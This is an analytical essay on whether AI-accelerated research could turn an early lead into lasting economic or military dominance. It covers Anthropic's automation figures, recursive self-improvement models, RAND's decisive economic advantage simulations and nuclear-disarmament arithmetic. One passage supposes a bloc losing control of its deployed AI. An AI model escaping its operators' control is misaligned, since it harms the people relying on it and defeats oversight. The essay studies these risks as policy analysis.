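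If each company speeds up only when its own systems are good enough, the follower has to wait. In the 12 months after the leader speeds up, the leader makes 12 doublings and the follower makes three, so the gap grows from three doublings (a factor of 8) to 12 (a factor of 4,096). The follower then reaches the point where the leader sped up and speeds up too, still 12 months behind.

If the speed-up reaches both companies on the same day, they both complete a doubling every month. The gap stays at three doublings, or a factor of 8, but the follower now covers that distance in three months. The lead has fallen from 12 months to three, even though the leader made no mistake.

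Real cases would fall in between. Both companies start at three doublings a year, and the leader speeds up to 12, a gain of nine. Let *p* be the share of that gain that stays private until the follower reaches the level the leader had at the moment of the speed-up. Until then the follower makes 3 + 9(1 − *p*) doublings a year, so it covers the three doublings between them in 36/(12 − 9*p*) months, which is also the new lead.

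| Private share of the speed-up | Lead afterwards | Capability gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 8 times |
| 10% | 3.2 months | 9 times |
| 50% | 4.8 months | 28 times |
| 90% | 9.2 months | 600 times |
| 100% | 12 months | 4,096 times |

Even when half of the speed-up is private, the lead falls by more than half, but the gap more than triples. Which matters more for power depends on what the leader wants to do. If it wants to break into a rival's networks this month, it needs a large gap, and the lead determines how long it can keep doing so before the rival has the same tools. When a reader asked Kokotajlo whether dominance would follow the lead in ideas, he answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

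The table leaves out two things that could help the leader. First, a follower with fewer chips may double only every two months with the same systems that let the leader double every month. Each doubling then takes the follower a month longer, so the lead grows by a month per doubling. Second, more capable AI can bring in money for more chips, a feedback that RAND has modelled for whole economies.

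The table also assumes that shared progress reaches everyone immediately. If the leader's discoveries instead take six months to leak, however fast research is going, the leader keeps six months of progress to itself. That is a factor of just under 3 at a four-month doubling time and a factor of 64 at a one-month doubling time. A reader raised a similar point with Kokotajlo, who agreed that society would not speed up as much as the technology. He thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether slow leaks would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

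### How much AI research AI does

In 2026 the most likely source of a large private speed-up is automated AI research. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figures use an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Led" corresponds to AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI collaborates under close direction) or above, and none was at AL5.

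Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure by rating itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figure measures who does the work, so it provides little evidence of how much faster the work gets done.

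According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. That is well below the fourfold speed-up in the example above.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer now merges eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now can't review the code fast enough. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

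Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey had problems with its sample size, framing and the detail of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI automated all of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks, the main existing data, may not reflect automation inside companies. They suggest tracking other measures, such as capital's share of the research budget.

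METR's own test found less automation than the company figures might suggest. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, so $10,000 would buy roughly 4% from people. Working alone, the AI models made only small contributions. People had already heavily optimised the version the models started from, so the result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which describes AI agents as robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

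### Whether the acceleration would feed itself

Twice the speed is useful, but the large gaps in the table would need much more. They might appear if better AI improved the next AI by enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen without any growth in staff or computing power. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

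1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, using Epoch's index, on which tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

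Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only a little over 4% per point.

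The result is fragile, though. Dividing the gain evenly over 16 points hides any recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. One estimate listed in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if the other inputs stayed the same. The estimated return of 9% would then exceed it. Two members of the team, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

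A 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automated research could cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress driven by better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite that report among studies of past software progress, which found that better algorithms alone have not sped up further improvements enough to sustain an acceleration. An explosion would therefore need an additional feedback, such as AI that does the research. Past progress can't show how strong that feedback would be, because people did nearly all of the research.

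The main objection to such an explosion is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A million automated researchers would get little done if they had to wait for the same chips. The strength of this objection depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

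Better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips, however much the algorithms improve. One study offers some evidence for a milder version of this effect. It found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

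A shortage of chips makes a sudden explosion in AI progress less likely, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower. American companies have many more chips than Chinese companies, so they can run more automated researchers and more of the experiments those researchers propose. A Chinese company that copied every algorithm would still progress more slowly. The shortage is therefore a better argument against a sudden explosion than against a slowly lengthening American lead.

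AI might also get much better at AI research without getting better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Some of these gains would soon reach a ceiling. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. A leader could then pull far ahead on benchmarks for a few months without gaining much military or broader economic advantage.

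### Shared and private progress in 2026

A speed-up that only one company has can lengthen its lead even if research doesn't keep accelerating. If AI made one company's research 1.5 times as fast as its rival's, the company would make 18 months of its rival's progress every year, so its lead would grow by six months a year. Anthropic estimates that a speed-up of this size is possible now. But the lead would grow this way only if the rival lacked similar tools, and the leading companies sell theirs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's researchers have their own coding agents.

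The rankings also suggest that most of the speed-up is shared. If one company had a large private advantage that grew with each model, it should have stayed in first place. Instead, first place changes hands far more often than it did in GPT-4's day, when AI did much less of the research. The rankings leave out unreleased models, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The speed-up may be shared less between countries, since Chinese companies have less reliable access to American models.

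The clearest private advantage is early access to new models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. OpenAI may have done this. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart of OpenAI's figures in which the cost of the median researcher's daily AI use rose from around $150 in July to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that employees had gained access to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began to release it on September 3.

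If he is right, OpenAI had Astra about six weeks before its customers did. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, a gap that a rival could close with its next release. If it doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in the same period. The leader could widen the gap by keeping the model in-house for longer, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

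## When does an early lead become lasting economic dominance?

A company that sells its best model lets rivals learn from it, but the sales pay for more chips, which can widen the company's lead again. Similarly, if AI makes a country richer and the country invests the extra income in more AI, a rival could fall further behind every year even while copying the leader's ideas.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when an early lead would become lasting dominance. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A country that is only 10% richer than its rival may have this advantage if feedback is widening the gap, but even ten times the rival's income doesn't amount to one if the gap is closing.

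### Technology, deployment and hardware

Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each a country or an alliance. He assumes both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any work a person can. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). Technology is how much each worker, human or AI, produces. Hardware is the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on. Deployment is how much AI labour the economy uses. If a bloc has *a* AI workers for every human one, and each is *η* times as productive as a person, its effective workforce is 1 + ηa times its human workforce, and z is the logarithm of 1 + ηa.

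All the gaps are differences between natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Here Δy is the income gap. The table explains the other symbols and gives the ranges Sytsma tried. The last column has the values for a scenario he calls the "stable gap".

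| Symbol | Meaning | Range tried | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | 0.5 each |
| λx | Rate at which the technology gap fades (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | The same rate for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | The same rate for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
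| β | How much the leader's technology gains from experience of using more AI | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ | How strongly extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

The income gap is Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz), where κ is the logarithm of ordinary capital per worker and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both blocs, capital grows in step with productivity and the formula reduces to Δy = Δx + Δz. If investment responds slowly, the capital gap moves only 7% to 12% of the way toward the income gap each year.

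### When hardware is plentiful

In this model hardware is plentiful for as long as the leader's deployment gap is no larger than its hardware gap. The terms with τ and Δh then drop out, and technology and deployment depend only on each other. Once the head start has faded, both gaps shrink to zero if

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > βρ.

The sum is negative if the two gaps would, on balance, fade on their own. The inequality with βρ compares this fading with the feedback loop in which better technology leads to more deployment and experience with deployment improves the technology.

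A technology gap of 1 adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which fades by 15% a year, so it can sustain a deployment gap of 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of 2.7 × 0.2/0.15, or about 3.6. Because this is larger than the original technology gap, the lead keeps growing, even though each gap would fade by itself. The inequality gives the same result, since βρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is only 0.0225.

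With these values, the gap in log income would eventually double about every five years. Doubling that gap squares the ratio of the two incomes, so a leader would go from twice the follower's income to four times after five years and 16 times after ten.

Slow investment delays the income gap but does not prevent it. It adds a capital gap that always stabilizes on its own, so the two conditions stay the same.

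### When hardware is scarce

A country can't use more AI than its hardware can run. When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, Δh takes the place of Δz in both the technology equation and the income gap. The leader can then pull away only by turning its extra income into hardware. If investment responds quickly, the gaps shrink to zero when three conditions hold:

1. τ > λz, so the shortage restrains deployment;
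2. λx + λh + μ < 0, so technology and hardware gaps fade on balance;
3. λx(λh + μ) > βμ, so the loop through income and hardware is too weak to sustain itself.

The stable-gap values meet all three conditions. τ is 0.4 and λz is −0.15. The sum of λx, λh and μ is −0.25. βμ is 0.01, which is less than λx(λh + μ), at −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015. A technology gap of 1 can now support a gap of only two-thirds, so the gap cannot diverge by that route.

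If investment is slow, hardware, technology and capital all affect one another, which complicates the conditions. The shortage still has to restrain deployment. In addition, the growth rates γ of the other three gaps satisfy Sytsma's equation γ³ + a₁γ² + a₂γ + a₃ = 0, and those gaps shrink if a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all positive and a₁a₂ is greater than a₃. His formula for a₃ is positive exactly when λx(λh + μ) > βμ, so the inequality from the fast-investment case still has to hold. The stable-gap values pass this test too.

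But a shrinking gap can still last a long time. With fast investment and scarce hardware, the slowest-fading part of the stable gap takes about 32 years to halve, so Sytsma's 20-year simulation shows a lasting but limited advantage. This is convergence in his model, but a government living with the gap for a generation might see little difference from a permanent one.

A lead can keep growing even when hardware is scarce. In another of Sytsma's scenarios, all three gaps fade by 20% a year, β and ρ are 0.9, and μ is 0.1. βμ is then 0.09 and λx(λh + μ) is only 0.02, so the lead diverges even without AI speeding up its own development. But 0.9 is an extreme value for β. It means that a leader with 2.7 times as much AI in use as the follower would learn enough from it to improve its technology about 2.5-fold a year relative to the follower's, before any fading. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody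 has the data to estimate β or ρ.

In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he points out that the country with the best models may not be the one that benefits from these loops. China has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. It could therefore gain an economic advantage without leading in models, and American export controls aimed at frontier capability might not prevent that.

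### What 4,000 simulations found

Since most of the numbers are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment. He counted how many runs converged and how many diverged so far that the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years.

| Head start | Converge, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Converge, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
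|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converged, and the length of the head start didn't change that share, because the equations' conditions for convergence don't include φ, ξ or ψ. A longer head start makes the initial gap bigger, so a diverging lead reaches 100-fold sooner, but it can't make a converging lead diverge.

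A 12-month head start here means a year in which outside advantages widen the gaps between leader and follower, which is not quite the same as a one-year lead. At the top of the range, φ = 1, those advantages would make the leader's technology about 2.7 times as good as the follower's by the end of the year, while at the bottom they would have no effect. How long the follower would need to catch up depends on everything else in the model.

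In more than a quarter of all runs, the leader and follower diverged but the gap stayed below 100-fold. The leader in these runs was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, so the four-fifths of simulations that diverged should not all be counted as dominance.

The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years from equal incomes. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as world growth of more than 30% a year. Most forecasts by economists are far lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year and another estimate of 2.8 points. If only the leader got the extra 2.8 points, it would be about 74% richer than the follower after 20 years and would need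 more than 160 years to become 100 times richer. But both estimates are from 2023, and neither assumes that AI can do every job. Goldman Sachs expected it to replace 7% of American employment.

### How much depends on self-reinforcing technology

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. In these runs, a technology lead widens without help from deployment or hardware, as in an intelligence explosion. Another 80 runs reached the gap by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two reached it through the loop between technology and deployment alone, because hardware usually limits how far a deployment gap can grow.

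These shares reflect the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is positive. A positive λx always leads to divergence here. Since λz is always negative, λx·λz is then negative and can't exceed βρ. Given his ranges, a positive λx also guarantees divergence under the condition for scarce hardware. His range for λx therefore guaranteed that more than 60% of the runs would diverge.

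About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, between 5% and 6%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that technology will reinforce itself would therefore get about a 13% chance of a 100-fold gap, compared with 51% in the full set of simulations. The 13% figure still depends on all of Sytsma's other ranges being right.

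Sytsma based the top of the range for λx on estimates of what automated AI research could do. AI software now improves by about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to doubling every six months. He assumed that automation would quadruple this rate, that half of software progress would carry over to technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up would be unavailable to the follower. These assumptions give 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5. With a twofold speed-up, the same formula gives about 0.18, and in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

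The formula also seems to measure the wrong thing. If the leader's software improves faster by a fixed amount, the logarithmic gap grows by the same amount every year, which is the effect of φ. The λx term makes the yearly increase itself grow with the gap. That much stronger claim would be true if getting further ahead also gave the leader a bigger speed-up than the follower, but a constant fourfold speed-up doesn't show this.

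So far there is little sign of a strongly positive λx between countries, because Chinese models haven't fallen steadily further behind American ones since 2023. That could change once AI does most of the research.

### If catching up gets easier

The model also assumes that the follower's catch-up is proportional to the gap, however large the gap. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy, and old technology is usually easier to copy than the newest. Sytsma says that if catch-up grew more than proportionally with the gap, fewer leads would keep widening, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large but finite gap.

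How large the lead becomes depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap widens. For technology alone, suppose λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the log gap. It reaches zero when the gap is 2, so the leader's technology levels off at about 7.4 times the follower's. If λx falls by only 0.02 per unit, the gap levels off at 5 and the ratio is almost 150. These outcomes look the same in the linear model because the lead grows at first in both cases.

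Other omissions could favour either side. The model leaves out trade in goods and services, which might spread the benefits of AI to the follower or leave it dependent on the leader. It has no third countries, so the follower can't form an alliance and no country can switch sides. Its institutions also don't respond to the growing gap, although a government that saw a rival's economy pulling away would probably raise taxes, subsidise chips or threaten war long before the gap reached 100-fold.

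Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators want. A bloc that rushed to deploy AGI and lost control of it would count as the winner in this model until its income collapsed. The results therefore apply only if the leader already knows how to control its AI.

The assumption that AI can replace every worker matters less than it seems. In an appendix, Sytsma treats people and AI as imperfect substitutes. Extra AI then adds less to output while people still do much of the work, which weakens the feedback loops that run through deployment. This effect disappears as AI takes over more of the economy, so a decisive economic advantage could still develop later or by a different route.

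### What the follower can do

Sytsma reran the extreme cases to see whether the follower could stop them. In each run, he changed the parameters to represent one of two policies once the leader had five times the follower's income.

The more aggressive policy, which he calls full-stack denial, combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of new hardware. At medium strength, it reduces β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. At medium strength, it reduces β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth, and lowers λz by 0.02. The changes are half as large in the weak versions and one and a half times as large in the strong versions.

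| Share of runs in which the policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-reinforcing technology | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Containment, self-reinforcing technology | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, no self-reinforcement | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, no self-reinforcement | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

In runs where technology reinforced itself, even strong denial usually failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by only about a year. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial nearly always prevented the gap, and in the few runs where it didn't, it delayed the gap by almost seven years.

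The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because the modeled changes are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which makes it negative only if it started below 0.06. About 12% of the positive values Sytsma sampled are that low, close to the 11.5% of runs in which the policy succeeded. The weak and medium versions would turn 4% and 8% of the positive values negative, also close to their success rates. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do much better. Nobody knows whether a real policy could do that, so these results are poor evidence that an intelligence explosion would be unstoppable.

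Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best when technology is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower acted early, and far fewer if it waited. Without self-reinforcement, timing hardly changed the effect of strong denial at first, but the difference between weak and strong denial was large.

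The follower would at least have some time. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median extreme run took about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some took only three years. The follower also needs a way to carry out the policy. It can restrict the leader's chips or data centres only if it controls something the leader needs to build them.

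### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking or coercing anyone. He first observes that economies now grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both double their output every 30 years, the ratio between their outputs stays the same.

AGI could change this because a country could use its output to make more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and those workers would produce more output. Davidson illustrates the result with the formula

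Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Without trade or copying, the country that starts out largest becomes an ever bigger share of the world economy. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before growth reaches physical limits.

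Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another. At today's growth of 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path of accelerating growth, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

A one-year lead is worth far less. Seven doublings fit into one year only if output doubles about every seven and a half weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but he expected physical capital to double roughly once a year just after AGI. At that rate, a one-year lead would make the leader's economy only twice the size of an otherwise equal follower's.

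### Trade and the half-way mark

Trade makes it harder to outgrow everyone else. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

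Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have over 70% of the total. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with industrialisation, and takes its title from Kenneth Pomeranz's book about how Europe's economy pulled away from China's.

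But the British precedent is weak support for a quick rise past half of the world economy. Britain's rise took four centuries, started from a very small share and never brought it near half. Tripling a share of 25% is much harder than multiplying a share of 1% by eight, because the country has to displace far more of everyone else's production.

A coalition would start closer to economic dominance than a single country would. Davidson says the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The shares he lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the coalition would fall below half if even Australia left.

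Members of a coalition might also worry about being left behind next. If 51 people in a group of 100 equal producers can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised firms in several countries, such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Davidson accepts that suddenly cutting off trade would be expensive, and imagines output falling to a third of its previous level in every country. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could resume outgrowing everyone else. If its output was doubling every year, it would recover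 fairly soon. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get a better trade deal.

### Copying at machine speed

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent everything, while followers can buy its products and take them apart. He thinks the leader could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying.

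American companies' own incentives would work against that effort. American AI companies would have plenty of automated researchers, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. The companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would use them to build advanced robots in Germany. The German government could tax the output, and the next generation of robots would start out in Germany too. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson thinks the most likely way around this problem is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

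Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, repeating his 2019 argument that ideas wouldn't leak faster just because research sped up, so a new product would be obsolete by the time people elsewhere had learned to make it. Spying would also become harder, because few or no people would know the important secrets.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with invention. Kokotajlo replied that in a fast intelligence explosion, AI six months behind would be far too slow. Davidson conceded that this was plausible, but added that the explosion must eventually run out, after which other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. Whether they would then be too late depends on how quickly factories and robots multiply. If physical capital doubled in less than three months, the leader might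 already have most of the world's useful capital, but if doubling took a year, a six-month lead would leave others plenty of time.

A short lead also weakens the leader's position with its suppliers. Davidson noted that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and make a deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence could bypass ASML by hiring its staff, buying from its suppliers or stealing its data. Davidson doubted that stealing would work and expected that replacing ASML's machines would take many months, which could use up most of the lead.

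Even overwhelming wealth wouldn't necessarily let the leader control other countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reminded Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but both countries have nuclear weapons.

### Resources in space

Growth on Earth would eventually reach the limits of technology and resources. The leader would then stop growing and the followers would catch up, so even a very large economic lead would be temporary. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the remaining energy when collecting it became possible, the country could keep that share after its technological advantage was gone.

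This would preserve dominance but might not create it. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others realised what was at stake and resisted. It could take nearly everything only if arriving first gave it a decisive advantage, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

### Could one company do it?

A company is easier to coordinate than a country, and it would have no reason to help competitors copy its technology. But it starts with far less capital. In the Forethought essay, Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's monopoly lasts another nine months, its capital has to double every month to overtake the rest, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.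 At the one-year doubling time he expected just after AGI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion by then.

Davidson later decided that he should have used the doubling time for robots at the end of an intelligence explosion, when AI would be much better at designing them. That made him think success was more plausible. He suggested a scenario in which a company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month at first and then faster. The doubling would have to speed up dramatically, because six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion. He said he would still bet against the company, even before considering whether its government would let it try.

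## Could a lead be turned into lasting control over rivals?

A leader that wanted lasting control would first have to turn its better models into military or political power. It would then have to stop its rivals from retaliating and set up an order that would last after they caught up. It would have to do most of this while it was still ahead, and keep control of its own AI throughout.

Mateusz notes that people who call for a race mostly advise getting powerful AI first and seldom explain what the winner would do next. If the plan needs both building the models and three later steps to work, and each has an independent 70% chance, the whole plan has only a 24% chance of success. The steps aren't independent, though. An AI that could design a defence against nuclear missiles would probably also be good at running a surveillance state, so someone who expects true superintelligence can reasonably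 put the odds much higher.

### From better models to usable power

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country with the only superintelligence could speed up all military research at once and might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue its rivals in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also remove the nuclear threat and leave rivals at the leader's mercy.

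Hacking is probably the quickest way to dominate a rival without nuclear weapons because it needs no factories. Power grids and water systems often run on software that nobody has updated for years, and a leader whose models could find the flaws might do great damage within weeks. But a cyberweapon makes a poor threat, because a rival that hears a convincing description of it can look for the flaw and repair it. Using the weapon gives up the surprise and still leaves the rival with its missiles.

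A leader could also offer rewards. Amodei, whom Mateusz quotes, wants a coalition of democracies to share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing group of countries that support its strategy. This could win allies without a war, but it works best if no other supplier has anything comparable. A country that disliked the coalition's terms could wait some months for an open-weight Chinese model of similar quality.

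Drones, sensors and missile defences have to come out of factories. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, relay the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. These delays don't necessarily shorten the leader's advantage, because the follower faces them too. Suppose that the leader's AI can design a new weapon today and the leader needs *b* months to build it. The follower's AI can design a defence *L* months from now, where *L* is the lead, and the follower then needs *c* months to build it. The weapon works unopposed for

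L + c − b

months. With a 12-month lead and 18 months of building on each side, that is 12 months. If the defence takes only six months to build, the advantage disappears before the leader can use it. Some defences, such as extra missile launchers and decoys, don't need frontier AI at all, so a follower that sees the weapon coming can start on them immediately.

### Nuclear retaliation

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if two conditions were met. First, the owner's military capability would have to grow very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. Second, the AI would have to defeat rivals' second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that can survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate.

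Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might turn a lead into lasting control over rivals. Better sensors could make the ocean "transparent", leaving submarines nowhere to hide. AI might also track mobile missile launchers, confuse enemy commanders with elaborate deceptions, or run a missile defence that stops every missile.

An almost perfect success rate against each launcher wouldn't be enough to disarm a rival. If the rival has 200 hidden launchers and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one survives, assuming the attempts are independent. To be 95% sure of destroying all 200, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.97% against each. The attempts might not be independent, since disabling the rival's command network could stop every launcher at once. But that method could also fail against all of them, and the leader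 could never rehearse it on the real targets.

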